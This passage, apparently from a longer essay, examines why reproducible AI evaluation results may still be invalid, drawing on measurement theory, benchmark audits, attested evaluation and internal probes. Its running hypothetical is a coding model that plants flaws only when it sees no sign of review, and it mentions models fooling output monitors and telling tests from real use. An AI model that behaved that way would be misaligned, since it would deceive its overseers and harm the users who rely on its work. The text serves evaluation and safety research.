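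Goodman, Fanelli and Ioannidis (2016) warn in *What does research reproducibility mean?* that misunderstandings arise when terms like "reproducibility" stand in for "truth". They distinguish methods reproducibility (the same procedure gives the same result), results reproducibility (a new study gives a matching result) and inferential reproducibility. Sense About Science USA's *What do we mean by “reproducibility”?* explains the last as whether two researchers who know of exactly the same studies would draw the same conclusions.

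People who accept the same test results may still disagree about what those results show. METR and Anthropic, for example, differed over whether Claude Opus 4.6 could hide dangerous goals. Rerunning Anthropic's tests would not have settled that disagreement, because METR did not dispute the results.

Passing one kind of check is also a poor guide to passing another. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, large studies of the social and behavioural sciences found almost no correlation between reproducibility, robustness and replicability. In one of these studies, 74% of reanalyses reached the same qualitative conclusion as the original, but only 34% closely matched its numerical estimate. In another, about half of published claims replicated with new data. These figures come from research on people, so the rates for AI evaluations may be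 quite different.

### What a second clean record adds

When the second laboratory obtains the provider's result, four explanations of that result become less likely:

- *Invention:* the provider made the record up.
- *Transcription error:* somebody copied a wrong figure or read the wrong file.
- *An undisclosed setting:* the result depended on something the provider did not report, such as an instruction to take special care.
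- *A lucky draw:* the model sometimes plants flaws but happened not to do so in the provider's run.

A rerun helps rule out luck only if the model makes its random choices afresh. A model that plants a flaw at random in 1 task in 10,000 has a 37% chance of a clean record over 10,000 tasks, and a 14% chance of two clean records in a row. But if both laboratories use the same seed, the number that starts the sequence of random choices, the model may write exactly the same programs twice. The rerun would then be excellent evidence that the first laboratory did not make up its result, but it would not make luck a less likely explanation for the clean record.

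Successful reruns, however many, cannot rule out other explanations. The reviewers' tools may miss a certain kind of flaw, and then the second laboratory will miss it too. The tasks may measure something other than the tendency in the claim. Or the model may behave differently when nobody reviews its work. The National Academies compare repeated measurements to arrows that land close together in the outer ring of a target. Without knowing where the bull's eye is, an observer cannot tell whether a tight cluster is accurate or consistently off.

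In the earlier Bayesian example, a genuine pass lowered the probability of a hidden tendency from 5% to 2.1%. How much a rerun adds depends on how far the regulator trusts the provider's record. Suppose the regulator thinks there is a 10% chance that the clean record is fictitious, whatever the model is like. The reported pass then lowers the probability to about 2.4%, and a successful rerun lowers it to 2.1%. If the regulator puts that chance at 50%, the reported pass lowers the probability only to 3.6%, and the rerun again brings it to 2.1%. A successful rerun gives the regulator the full value of the original test, so it provides no evidence about a hidden tendency that always evades that test.

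To establish more than that value, the second laboratory has to change something. *Rethinking Reproducibility in the Classical (HPC)-Quantum Era* (2026), drawing on work in the philosophy of science, explains that agreement between independent methods is evidence against an error peculiar to one of them. For instance, human reviewers and an automated code analyser are unlikely to overlook exactly the same flaws. But if both examine the same 10,000 programs, their agreement is still evidence only about work the model did under review.

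### The case for requiring reproducible evidence

Even this limited assurance is often unavailable for claims about AI safety. Vishwarupe and colleagues describe an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are the hardest to reproduce. In their account, results on standard image-recognition tests are the easiest, because researchers usually release the code, the model's weights and a fixed test set. Reports of a model's refusal rate on harmful requests often give only a summary figure. Summaries of red-teaming for dangerous weapons may omit the protocol, and broad conclusions that a model poses low systemic risk give outsiders almost no method to trace.

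The ordering is plausible, but it comes from Vishwarupe and colleagues' own grading of five types of claim, not a measured correlation. They also cite the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, in which developers scored an average of 40 out of 100 and none adequately disclosed how much its test questions overlapped with its training data. Part of the inversion has a legitimate reason, since instructions for testing whether a model can help build a weapon may help someone build one.

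They want NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, to require a claim inventory from any paper that makes a safety claim about an advanced model. The authors would list each claim, the materials needed to check it and the uncertainties that affect it. A scope statement would specify which version of the model they tested, in what environment, and with which other components, such as monitors or human reviewers. Each claim would then fall into one of three tiers:

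| Tier | What the authors disclose | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Prompts, code, scoring rules, data and model version, sufficient for a rerun | Ordinary empirical conclusions |
| Controlled | The same materials, privately, to a confidential panel or approved auditors, with a public summary | Strong but qualified conclusions |
| Restricted | Only the claim and the reasons why even confidential review is impossible | Context, but no conclusion that a model is below a danger threshold or fit for release |

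The restricted tier is the most original part of the proposal, because a developer that keeps its evidence to itself has to give up the conclusion that evidence supports. The controlled tier depends on finding suitable reviewers, and Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge that the pool is small and overlaps with the companies under review. Their pilot would cover at most five papers a year, with a panel of five to seven people from academia and government AI safety institutes.

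In the coding provider's case, the scope statement would be more useful than the rerun. The provider would have to write in it that reviewers examined all 10,000 tasks, next to a claim about work that the model expects nobody to review. Anyone could then see the mismatch without running any tasks. However, the rules would apply only to conference papers. Companies make most of their governance claims in system cards and risk reports, which would be exempt unless regulators or the companies adopted the same format.

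Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams argue that unreliable AI research leaves policymakers unable to tell which risks deserve attention and makes it easier for industry to steer regulation. Their main example is *Growth in a Time of Debt*, a 2010 economics paper by Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff that reported sharply lower growth in countries with high public debt. Governments cited such findings to support spending cuts. Other economists later found missing data and calculation errors, and their corrected analysis showed no consistent pattern.

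The example strongly supports letting outsiders check the data and calculations behind policy. It is less useful as a guide to hidden objectives, because the errors were in the paper's own spreadsheet, where a second person could find them. Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend preregistration (publishing the hypothesis and method before the experiment), larger samples and the publication of negative results. These remedies mainly target researchers who are too eager to report an effect, whereas a developer preparing a release would like to report that it found no sabotage. Preregistration would still help, because it would make it harder for the developer to drop a test that went badly.

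### Whether reproduction finds distorted measurements

Vishwarupe and colleagues go further and call reproducibility "the standard mechanism" for identifying and correcting distortions in measurement. They cite no source for this claim, and their four examples of distortion mostly count against it.

One example concerns attack success rates, which measure how often attempts to make a model misbehave succeed. Chouldechova and colleagues found that researchers often compare rates measured in different ways. Each rate might reproduce perfectly, and the comparison would still be unsound. In another example, Panfilov and colleagues found that models could give dishonest answers that fooled every output monitor tested. A rerun with the same monitor would return the same wrong score. The other two examples are the limits of black-box access and the ability of models to distinguish tests from real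 use. A laboratory that repeats the test with the same access and the same cues has both problems too.

Access to the materials does expose such distortions. A critic with the prompts and scoring rules can see that two studies counted success differently, or can try another monitor on the saved answers. Developers have to release these materials to make a rerun possible, so a reproducibility requirement would help critics even if nobody reran anything. Vishwarupe and colleagues come close to this weaker position in their reply to critics. They concede that reproducibility does not remove uncertainty about behaviour in use but makes it "traceable".

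### Why AI evaluations are hard to reproduce

Even a cooperative developer may be unable to give outsiders everything they need to reproduce a result. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) show how much a score can depend on the set-up. They gave 500 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark of general knowledge, to a compressed version of Meta's small model Llama 3.1. The model scored 51.4%, 52.6% and 48.6% in three runs on different computer configurations. They attribute these differences to random sampling. An uncompressed version with a different limit on input length scored 58.9%. The model's published score is 66.7%, and they attribute the remaining difference to the prompt, which included five worked examples in the published test.

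Scoring rules also affect the result. In the 51.4% score, answers that the software could not parse count as wrong, and leaving them out raises the score to 57.4%. Someone who knew only the model's name and the benchmark could therefore get a score anywhere from about 49% to 67% without making a mistake.

Tests of AI agents have more settings that can affect the result. An agent's results depend on its harness (or scaffold), and a small change to the harness can alter every later step of a task. If another language model grades the transcripts, its version and instructions are also part of the test. The agent's logs may also lack the detail needed to show what happened. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (Solozobov, 2026) examined a small set of public records of agents' runs and found that none met the conditions for replaying a decision under altered circumstances.

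Developers' control over models and tests creates other obstacles. Many outsiders can reach a model only through the company's servers, and the company may update or withdraw it, so a rerun a year later may be impossible. Evaluators withhold test questions with good reason, since developers could train on published ones and some contain dangerous information. These obstacles make a failed reproduction hard to interpret. If the second laboratory found three planted flaws where the provider found none, it might have uncovered a hidden tendency, tested a newer version of the model, or used a stricter grader.

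### A reproducible effect that disappeared

Releasing the weights and the code removes many, but not all, of these obstacles. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, describes an attempt to reproduce LeWorldModel, a small "world model" that learns to predict the consequences of actions and uses its predictions to plan. The developers reported that the system reached about 87% of goals in TwoRoom, a simulation in which a dot must reach a goal in one of two rooms joined by a door.

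Singh ran the developers' own released weights. The settings in their code repository place the goal where the dot was 25 frames later in a recorded run. With those settings, the system reached 84% of goals in 50 trials, consistent with the published figure. The settings in their paper's appendix place the goal 100 frames later, and with them the same weights reached 14%. Singh also rebuilt the system from scratch. The new version did not learn properly until Singh corrected four conventions that appear in no configuration file, such as how to scale the images. As Singh points out, rerunning the developers' training code would have carried over these conventions without revealing them.

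The most instructive result was one of Singh's own. Critics had argued that such systems plan badly when the route to a goal leads away from it at first, for example through a door. Singh tested this with 110 pairs of goals matched by distance, one in the dot's own room and the other across the wall. Before running any trials, Singh committed the design, the rule for interpreting each outcome and the full list of trials to the repository.

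| What Singh tested | Goals reached in the same room | Goals reached across the wall | Difference in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint, as planned | 79.1% | 40.0% | +39.1 |
| Same checkpoint, with the scale of its actions corrected | 74.5% | 61.8% | +12.7 |
| New checkpoint, trained with all four conventions corrected | 14.5% | 20.9% | −6.4 |

Chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one in the planned test less than once in ten million attempts. But most of the difference disappeared when Singh corrected an error in how the test ran the model, and on the new checkpoint (a saved set of a model's weights) there was no detectable difference in either direction.

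Singh's evaluations are deterministic, so anyone who reran the planned test on the earlier checkpoint would have obtained the same 39.1 points. The test also had two of the safeguards that Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams recommend, preregistration and an adequate sample. Singh discovered that the effect was specific to one checkpoint, driven in one way, rather than general to the method, only by changing the conditions, because neither these safeguards nor a perfect reproduction could have shown it.

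The case covers only one toy environment, and Singh trained each version only once. The new checkpoint reached so few goals overall that a real difference could have been hard to see. Still, developers of language models also test intermediate checkpoints and then continue training, so the version they release may not be the one they tested. If a sabotage test finds no problem in a launch candidate, the developer needs a further argument or another test to extend that result to the released model.

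### Attested evaluation

Companies rarely let outsiders have the weights of their most advanced models, and auditors have reasons to keep their test questions from the companies. Schnabl and colleagues propose a way to produce a trustworthy record without either side revealing its secrets. Their method uses a trusted execution environment, or enclave, a sealed and encrypted area of a computer whose contents even the computer's owner cannot read. It also uses hashes, short fingerprints that change if anyone alters a file. The procedure has five steps:

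1. The auditor and the regulator agree on the test code and the test data.
2. The enclave starts from published software and issues an attestation, a statement signed with the hardware maker's secret key, which proves what software it is running.
3. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model in encrypted form, and the auditor does the same with the test.
4. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result.
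5. It publishes a second attestation that ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the test data.

When a customer later uses the model in another enclave, the enclave checks that the model's hash matches the one in the public record. The customer then knows that the answers come from the model that produced the published result. If everything works, this rules out an invented result, a transcription error and a swapped model without a rerun.

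The guarantee depends on trusting the maker of the hardware, which in the prototype was Amazon. Running the test on several makers' hardware would reduce reliance on any one maker, but a flaw in any of the hardware could leak the model or the questions. The prototype was also slow and expensive, producing 1.84 tokens (short pieces of text) a second at $5.80 per 100,000, compared with 202 a second at $0.12 for an ordinary graphics processor. If each of the coding provider's 10,000 tasks required 2,000 tokens, one enclave would need about four months, and the graphics processor a little over a day. Schnabl and colleagues expect enclaves on graphics processors to reduce the extra cost to as little as five times, though they note that the technology did not yet support models too large for a single processor.

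The researchers had to compress the model to fit it into the enclave, and their design lets a developer have the compressed version audited and then offer customers the full one. The attestation proves that the compressed version was derived from the full one, but not that the two behave alike. On MMLU, the compressed version scored 51.4% and the full version scored 58.9%.

Even an attestation for the full model would not show whether the test has construct validity, that is, whether it measures the property the governance claim is about. The model still receives any cues in the prompts that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars could have received a valid attestation, because the cars sold to customers ran the same software that recognised the emissions test.

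## Why a reproducible result can be invalid

The emissions readings from Volkswagen's diesel cars were repeatable and accurate for the cars on the test stand. Regulators went wrong by assuming that the readings also applied to the cars on the road.

Validity is the degree to which evidence and theory support an interpretation of a test score for a given use. *Measurement to Meaning* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) takes this definition from the American standards for educational and psychological testing. Under this definition, nobody can certify a test as valid once and for all, because the same scores may support one claim and not another. The paper gives the example of a system that solves problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. Its success is reasonable evidence that it can also answer textbook questions on linear algebra, but weak evidence that it reasons like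 a human expert, since human reasoning also includes common sense and adaptability.

Likewise, the coding provider's 10,000 clean tasks support a claim about reviewed work much better than a claim about unreviewed work.

### Kinds of validity

Salaudeen and colleagues separate claims about a criterion, which people can measure directly, from claims about a construct, which they cannot. The share of existing programs that a model breaks is a criterion, while mathematical reasoning and hidden objectives are constructs. Psychologists distinguish several kinds of validity, and each raises a different doubt about the coding record.

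| Kind of validity | What it requires | Question for the coding provider |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The tasks cover what the claim covers | Do the tasks include the large, old and security-sensitive programs that customers bring? |
| Criterion | Scores agree with a trusted measure taken at the same time, or predict a later outcome | Do models with clean records turn out to have planted fewer flaws when specialists inspect customers' programs? |
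| Construct | Scores reflect the attribute in the claim and nothing else | Is the record clean because the model has no tendency to plant flaws, or because it lacks the skill? |
| External | The result holds in other settings | Does the model behave the same way when nobody reviews its work? |

Paskov and colleagues treat construct validity as part of external validity, while Salaudeen and colleagues keep the two separate and add consequential validity, which concerns the effects of using a test. For example, if the provider trained its model to satisfy the flaw detector, the model might learn to write flaws that the detector misses.

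### Rival accounts of validity

Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) addresses a problem much like that of hidden objectives. Someone who designs a test of anxiety has no direct measure of anxiety to check it against. Cronbach and Meehl proposed stating a theory of the attribute, deriving observable predictions from it, and testing those. A theory of sabotage by coding models might predict that flaws become more common when there are fewer signs that the code will be reviewed, and that they cluster in code that controls access or permissions. If the predictions fail, either the test is poor or the theory is wrong. It can be hard to tell which, particularly for language models, because nobody has a well-developed theory of their objectives.

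Samuel Messick later brought all the kinds of evidence, including the consequences of using a test, under the single heading of construct validity. Michael Kane made the idea more practical by treating validation as an argument that leads from a score to a decision, with each step open to challenge. For the coding model, the argument has four steps:

1. *Scoring:* Reviewers found no planted flaws, so the 10,000 programs contain none.
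2. *Generalisation:* The programs contain none, so the model rarely plants flaws in reviewed work of this kind.
3. *Extrapolation:* The model rarely plants flaws in reviewed work, so it rarely plants them in unreviewed work.
4. *Decision:* Customers can therefore use the model without reviewing its code.

A second laboratory can check the scoring by rescoring the programs, and the generalisation by writing new tasks of the same kind. Neither tests the extrapolation, which is the step in dispute.

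Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden rejected this approach in *The Concept of Validity* (2004). In their account, a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. Validity is then a fact about the test and doesn't depend on what anyone argues. If language models don't have objectives, no test can validly measure a model's objective, although on Kane's approach "objective" might still be a defensible summary of how a model behaves.

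Both accounts count against the coding record. If a model plants flaws only when it finds no sign of review, its tendency to plant them does not affect its score under review, so by Borsboom's standard the test does not measure that tendency. Borsboom's standard is also harder to meet, because correlations alone are not enough and it requires an explanation of how the attribute produces the score.

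### The reliability ceiling

Reliability limits one kind of evidence for validity. Classical test theory, the traditional statistical account of test scores, treats an observed score X as the sum of a true score T and a random error E. The true score is the average a model would get over endless repetitions of the test, so it includes any consistent error. Reliability, r, is the variance of T divided by the variance of X, which is the share of variation in scores that reflects stable differences rather than random error.

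Let Y be a criterion, such as the number of planted flaws that specialists later find in customers' programs. If the random error has no connection with T or Y, any relation between X and Y comes through T, and

corr(X, Y) = corr(T, Y) × √r.

No correlation can exceed 1, so the score cannot correlate with any criterion more strongly than √r. A reliability of 0.81 therefore allows a correlation of at most 0.9. The correlation could still be zero, because the true score may have no relation to the criterion. If the true score correlates with the criterion at 0.3, a reliability of 0.81 gives a correlation of 0.27, and perfect reliability would raise it only to 0.3.

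The formula holds only if the error is unrelated to the criterion. If the same faulty language model grades both the test and the later inspection, its mistakes can make the two agree more than the formula allows. The high correlation would then be evidence about the grader.

Reliability also differs from exact reproducibility because it depends on how much true scores vary between models, so the same test can be reliable for one group of models and unreliable for another. Suppose the standard deviation is 4 points for models' true scores and 2 points for random error. Reliability is then 16 / (16 + 4), or 0.8. If the leading models later converge until the standard deviation of their true scores is 1 point, reliability falls to 1 / (1 + 4), or 0.2, even though the test is unchanged.

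A laboratory could reproduce every one of those scores exactly by fixing the random seed. Each run would then repeat the same error, and a different seed could still put the models in a different order. Conversely, a score that varies by 2 points between runs can reliably distinguish models that are 30 points apart.

Reliability also cannot be calculated when every model has a clean safety record. In AISI's sabotage tests, none of the four models committed any confirmed sabotage, so their scores did not vary. Reliability is then zero divided by zero, and the scores cannot correlate with any other measure.

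### A grader that is wrong in the same way every time

Suppose a model answers 80% of a test's questions correctly, but the automated grader rejects a fifth of the correct answers and accepts no wrong ones. The model's score is 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. If the fault is in the grader's fixed rules, anyone who regrades the same answers with the same grader will also get 64%. An attested evaluation would prove that the developer ran this model on this test, but it would also certify the 64% score.

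The harm this does depends on the claim. If the grader rejects a fifth of every model's correct answers, it still ranks the models in the right order. But a grader may reject some models' correct answers more often than others', perhaps because the models format them differently.

| Model | Correct answers | Share of correct answers rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 20% | 64% |
| B | 75% | 4% | 72% |

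Model B now appears better, and every rerun gives the same result. The error is more serious if the test measures a dangerous skill and the developer's rules require extra safeguards at 70%. Model A needs those safeguards, but its reproducible score is below the threshold.

Something similar happened with SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems that AI companies long used to compare coding models. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed to solve them. According to The Decoder's report, *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4% of the audited problems had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Because of how the 138 were chosen, the rate among the other 362 is probably lower.

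OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. Prior exposure tends to raise scores while faulty tests lower them, so a published score could be too high or too low. A rerun with the same problems and tests would have repeated both errors.

Graders can be too generous as well. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, cites a study that found flawed tasks in seven of ten benchmarks for AI agents. In one case, agents that did nothing passed 38% of the airline-booking tasks. Caban, who works for the software company Red Hat, proposes multiplying the shares of valid signal that remain after each stage of a test. If a test loses 30% of its valid signal in its tasks, 20% in its simulated users and 25% in its grading, this method estimates that at most 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.75, or 42%, remains. He presents this as a heuristic, not a theorem, and it can be too pessimistic.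 If all three stages spoiled the same tasks, as much as 70% could remain.

### A system that always gives the same answer

A system that gives the same default answer in every case is perfectly repeatable, but its answers carry no information about the individual cases. Han (2026) produced such a system in *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* while studying how language models handle loans. He gave a small language model from Meta 32 real credit applications and ran each one five times, with the model's random choices switched off. An earlier statistical model had approved 10 of the applications, referred 10 to a human and denied 12.

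The model repeated its decision and its full text every time for all 32 applications, and it approved all of them. Anyone monitoring only reproducibility would have given it a perfect score. A lender could hardly use a system that approves everyone, even though the earlier model's decisions do not establish who would repay.

Han found a less extreme version of the problem when he divided the work among many agents. With 50 agents and random choices switched back on, the small model denied 30 of the 32 applications, while a larger one referred 30 of them. In repeated runs, individual decisions matched the most common decision for the same application 74% of the time with the small model and 83% with the larger one. Much of this agreement arose because the systems had almost stopped distinguishing between applicants. With only 32 cases and two small models, the study shows that this can happen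 but not how often.

A flaw detector that always reports "no flaw" would give the coding provider a clean, reproducible record. If none of the 10,000 programs contained a planted flaw, the detector would also be 100% accurate on them. Testers could expose it by including some programs that contain flaws.

### Whether validity requires reproducibility

Because of the reliability ceiling, scores dominated by random error cannot support a claim about stable differences between models. Some findings, however, can be valid without being reproducible. For example, nobody needs to repeat Mythos 5's attempted attack on real people to establish that it happened. That finding depends on trustworthy logs and on ruling out other explanations, as an air accident investigator's finding does.

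Paskov and colleagues list reproducibility as one of four qualities of a good evaluation, alongside internal validity, external validity and portability. They accept that it may not apply to every kind of evaluation, but they want evaluators to justify its absence carefully. Portability means that different organisations can easily run the same evaluation on their own equipment. This makes results easier to reproduce, but organisations can just as easily run an evaluation whose grader is faulty.

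Changes to a system can also prevent reproduction without casting doubt on the original result. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus over 185 days. The second release reached the same decisions as the first, but agreement with the first then fell to 29 of the 32 cases. When he tried to turn off randomness in a later model, Claude Opus 5, Anthropic's servers rejected the request because the company had withdrawn that setting.

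Han found the same problem even in a system without a language model. He fitted a simple statistical credit model to 5,808 loan records and a second version to 7,745. The two were almost equally accurate overall, but they reached different decisions on 23 of 1,937 further applications. The old version put one applicant's risk at 0.5580, just above the 0.55 cutoff for denial, while the new one put it at 0.5488 and referred the case to a human. Each version repeated its own answer in all ten runs.

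An auditor who has only the new version cannot reproduce the denial, but the denial still happened, and the old version may have made it on sound grounds. Even if a rerun on the new version did reproduce the denial, it would be weak evidence of how the old version reached its decisions. A valid claim about a past decision requires good evidence about the system that made it. Keeping a runnable copy of the old version is the best way to preserve that evidence, and Han recovered the original denial from such a copy.

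### How well benchmark designers support their claims

Benchmark designers often publish little evidence that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% presented any evidence of construct validity, which could be as little as the designers' suggestion that their tasks better captured what users wanted. 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

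The reviewers also found that 78.2% of the articles defined what they were measuring, but that 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Benchmarks of alignment often had this problem, because terms such as "harmlessness" have no agreed meaning. Two laboratories could reproduce each other's harmlessness scores exactly and still disagree about whether the model is harmless. The review itself required judgement, and agreement between two reviewers coding the same article was only moderate (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance). A test may also be good even if the article describing it gives no evidence of validity.

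Safety benchmarks have further weaknesses. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for risks the designers had defined in advance, such as known tricks for bypassing a model's safeguards. 79% used the proportion of passes and failures as their main or only measure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguished harms by severity, and only 14 of those gave a principled reason for the distinction.

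Yu and colleagues point out that a refusal rate does not show how often users will encounter harm, because some requests are much more common than others. They suggest multiplying the share of requests in a harmful category that a model fails to refuse by that category's share of real requests. Their example uses refusal rates for Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, and a public collection of users' chats.

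| Category | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Unrefused per 100,000 requests, by the formula | Published figure, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1 | 1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 7 | 7 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 | 1,150 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 | 120 |

The last two published figures do not follow from the formula, and they wrongly make violence and extremism the largest category. The general point still holds after correction, since sexual content gets through about 130 times as often as hate and toxicity, although its refusal rate is only ten percentage points lower. Repeating the calculation can reveal this mistake, but not whether the benchmark's requests resemble those of real users or whether a request that is not refused leads to any harm.

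Regulators may care most about content validity, because no score can support a claim about a risk that the test leaves out. *Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice. None of the questions covered self-replication, self-improvement, automated AI research or evading human oversight. On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned a tendency to "hallucinate", or present false information as fact.

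The count covers only six benchmarks, mostly tests of general knowledge, reasoning and bias. Prandi and colleagues deliberately left out tests of coding and mathematics. A language model classified the questions, after agreeing well with human experts on a sample of 597. It put most questions from the general-knowledge test MMLU under hallucination, because a wrong answer to a factual question can count as a hallucination. The count does not include specialised tests such as AISI's sabotage scenarios, although Caban describes it as covering the "entire public benchmark corpus". It does show that a developer cannot support a claim about loss of control with high scores on these six benchmarks.

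Some faults appear only in the results for individual questions. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) examines a test of simple deduction with questions such as "Wolves are afraid of mice. Emily is a wolf. What is Emily afraid of?" Questions that draw on the same skill should show similar patterns of success and failure across models. These questions instead fell into groups that largely matched the correct answer, with every question whose answer was "sheep" in one group and nearly every question whose answer was "wolf" in another. Models may therefore have succeeded partly by favouring particular animals, perhaps because wolves are a plausible thing to fear. The paper also found MMLU questions that models with higher overall scores were more likely to get wrong, which can indicate an incorrect answer key.

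People who audit benchmarks can make similar mistakes. *Auditing the Audit*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, describes five failure modes that can change or reverse an audit's conclusion without the auditor noticing. In one, the auditor tries to alter the questions to see whether the model's score changes, but the software leaves them unchanged. The score stays the same, and the auditor wrongly concludes that it is robust. When the researchers applied a six-point check to their own audit of five safety benchmarks on two models, none of the ten benchmark-model pairs qualified as confirmatory evidence. The audit therefore could not confirm that the benchmarks are valid, but it did not show that they are invalid.

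### Building an argument for validity

Salaudeen and colleagues recommend starting from the claim. The evaluator decides whether it concerns a criterion or a construct, whether it goes beyond the property the test measured, and whether the reasoning relies on an intermediate construct. The further the claim is from the measurement, the more evidence it needs. If that evidence is missing, the evaluator can usually make a narrower claim instead of discarding the test.

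The provider's claim about how often its model breaks existing programs concerns a criterion, which a random sample of customers' jobs measures directly. The claim that the model has no tendency to plant flaws when its work goes unreviewed needs several other kinds of evidence, because that tendency is a construct and the test did not include unreviewed work.

Part of that evidence can come from comparing tests. Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske, in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (1959), proposed measuring several attributes, each by several methods. Different tests of the same attribute should agree strongly, which is convergent evidence. Tests of different attributes should agree less, even when they use the same method, which is discriminant evidence. Without the second requirement, two multiple-choice tests might seem to measure the same attribute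 when they agree only because some models are good at multiple choice.

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to 53 models and 56 benchmarks in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They dropped eight of the benchmarks from the main analysis because of scoring or saturation problems. They grouped the tests by the concept each was supposed to measure and compared how the tests ranked the models. The rankings from safety tests with the same label often correlated only weakly. For some pairs of tests about refusing harmful requests, detecting unsafe content or avoiding bias, the correlation was close to zero or negative. Two developers using different tests could therefore both report good "bias" scores even if their models behave differently.

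Tests that used the same format, such as multiple choice or free answers graded by a language model, tended to rank models similarly. In a statistical model that included both shared format and shared concept, format had about twice the effect (0.275 against 0.138). When Desai and colleagues distinguished only between tests graded by a language model and all others, sharing a concept no longer predicted more similar rankings.

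They also found that accuracy on BBQ, a widely used test of social bias, correlated more strongly with scores on reasoning tests than with scores on other bias tests. In one BBQ question, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the model is asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. So when a newer model improves on BBQ, the developer may be reporting better reasoning as reduced bias.

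Tests can also pass this kind of check. A test of over-refusal, a model's tendency to turn down harmless requests, gave results closer to those of other over-refusal tests than to those of tests of reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. The weak results for other safety tests have more than one possible explanation. "Bias" may cover several unrelated properties, in which case valid tests of it need not agree. Desai and colleagues also did not remove the influence of general ability, and that could make different capabilities look more alike than they are.

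A more direct check is to run the test on known-positive cases, which are models or programs that the testers know have the property. For the coding model, researchers could train twenty models to plant flaws when they find no sign of review, train twenty similar models not to, and run the provider's test on all forty. If every model gets a clean record, the test cannot detect the tendency. If the test separates the two groups, it can detect the tendency, at least when it has been deliberately trained in. The second group is needed because a test that flags all forty models is as uninformative as one that flags none.

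Evaluators can also compare test results with later outcomes. Before release, the provider could publish a prediction of how often its model will break customers' programs, then check it against their bug reports. Accurate predictions for several models in a row would be strong evidence that the test is useful for that purpose. Bean and colleagues found that only 31.2% of benchmark articles compared their results with a more realistic setting. The comparison is harder for planted flaws because a well-hidden flaw may never appear in a bug report, so a lack of reports wouldn't show whether the model is safe or good at sabotage. The method is also unsuitable for catastrophes, since it requires waiting to see whether they happen.

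### When varied methods support validity

Scientists seldom just repeat a procedure when they try to reproduce a result. They vary the instruments, the samples and the analysis, and if the result keeps appearing, they have good reason to believe that it is real. This is the reasoning behind convergent evidence. However, the agreement is weaker evidence if the methods could all have failed for the same reason.

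The earlier test catches 60% of unsafe models, and a pass lowers the probability that a model is unsafe from 5% to 2.1%. Passing three such tests lowers it to 0.3% if the tests fail independently of one another. Suppose instead that 30% of unsafe models respond to a cue that all three tests share, and so pass every time. Each test still catches 60% of unsafe models overall, but three passes lower the probability only to about 1.6%, and further tests with the same cue would hardly lower it more.

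The shared weakness may be hard to notice. Three laboratories might use different tasks and prompts but have the same language model grade the answers. Desai and colleagues' results suggest that sharing a grader could by itself make the laboratories' findings look alike. Caban makes a related point about simulated users. In one study, an agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which language model played the user. Graders may agree perfectly about such conversations even if the simulated user has distorted them.

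Varied methods work well for testing the claim that the coding model breaks fewer than 1 in 100 programs. Automated tests, human reviewers and customers' bug reports miss different faults, but if the true rate were much higher, each would probably reveal it. If the results from all three support the claim, the provider has a strong case.

To test the claim about hidden flaws, the provider has to vary whether the model sees signs of review. With customers' permission, it could have inspectors examine a random sample of finished jobs that had contained no such signs. Because nothing in the model's context revealed the inspection, the model could not have responded to it. If the inspectors had also shown that they could find planted flaws of the relevant kind, finding none in the sample would support the claim about unreviewed work, which rerunning the original 10,000 tasks could not do. The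 result would still apply only to the kinds of jobs sampled, and a model that plants a flaw once in a million jobs would almost certainly pass.

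## Whether evidence from inside the model closes the gap

Evidence from inside the model could add information that no record of outputs contains. A safe model and its harmful twin can produce identical transcripts under test, but Santos-Grueiro's theorem does not imply that they compute those transcripts in the same way. If the twin writes sound code only because something in its context suggests the code will be reviewed, its response to that cue may show in its activations even when the code is flawless.

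Only experiments can show whether examiners would find and recognise such a trace. Srivastava's theoretical comparison cannot show this, because only its white-box evaluator could sample from real use. Seth and Sankarapu propose linear probes, activation patching and comparisons of the model before and after training as internal evidence.

### How the three methods work

To build a linear probe for deception, a researcher takes these steps:

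1. Collect responses already labelled as honest or deceptive.
2. Run the model on each response and record its activations at one layer as a list of numbers, h.
3. Find a list of weights, w, and a constant, b, that make the score w·h + b high for deceptive responses and low for honest ones. (The product w·h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results.)
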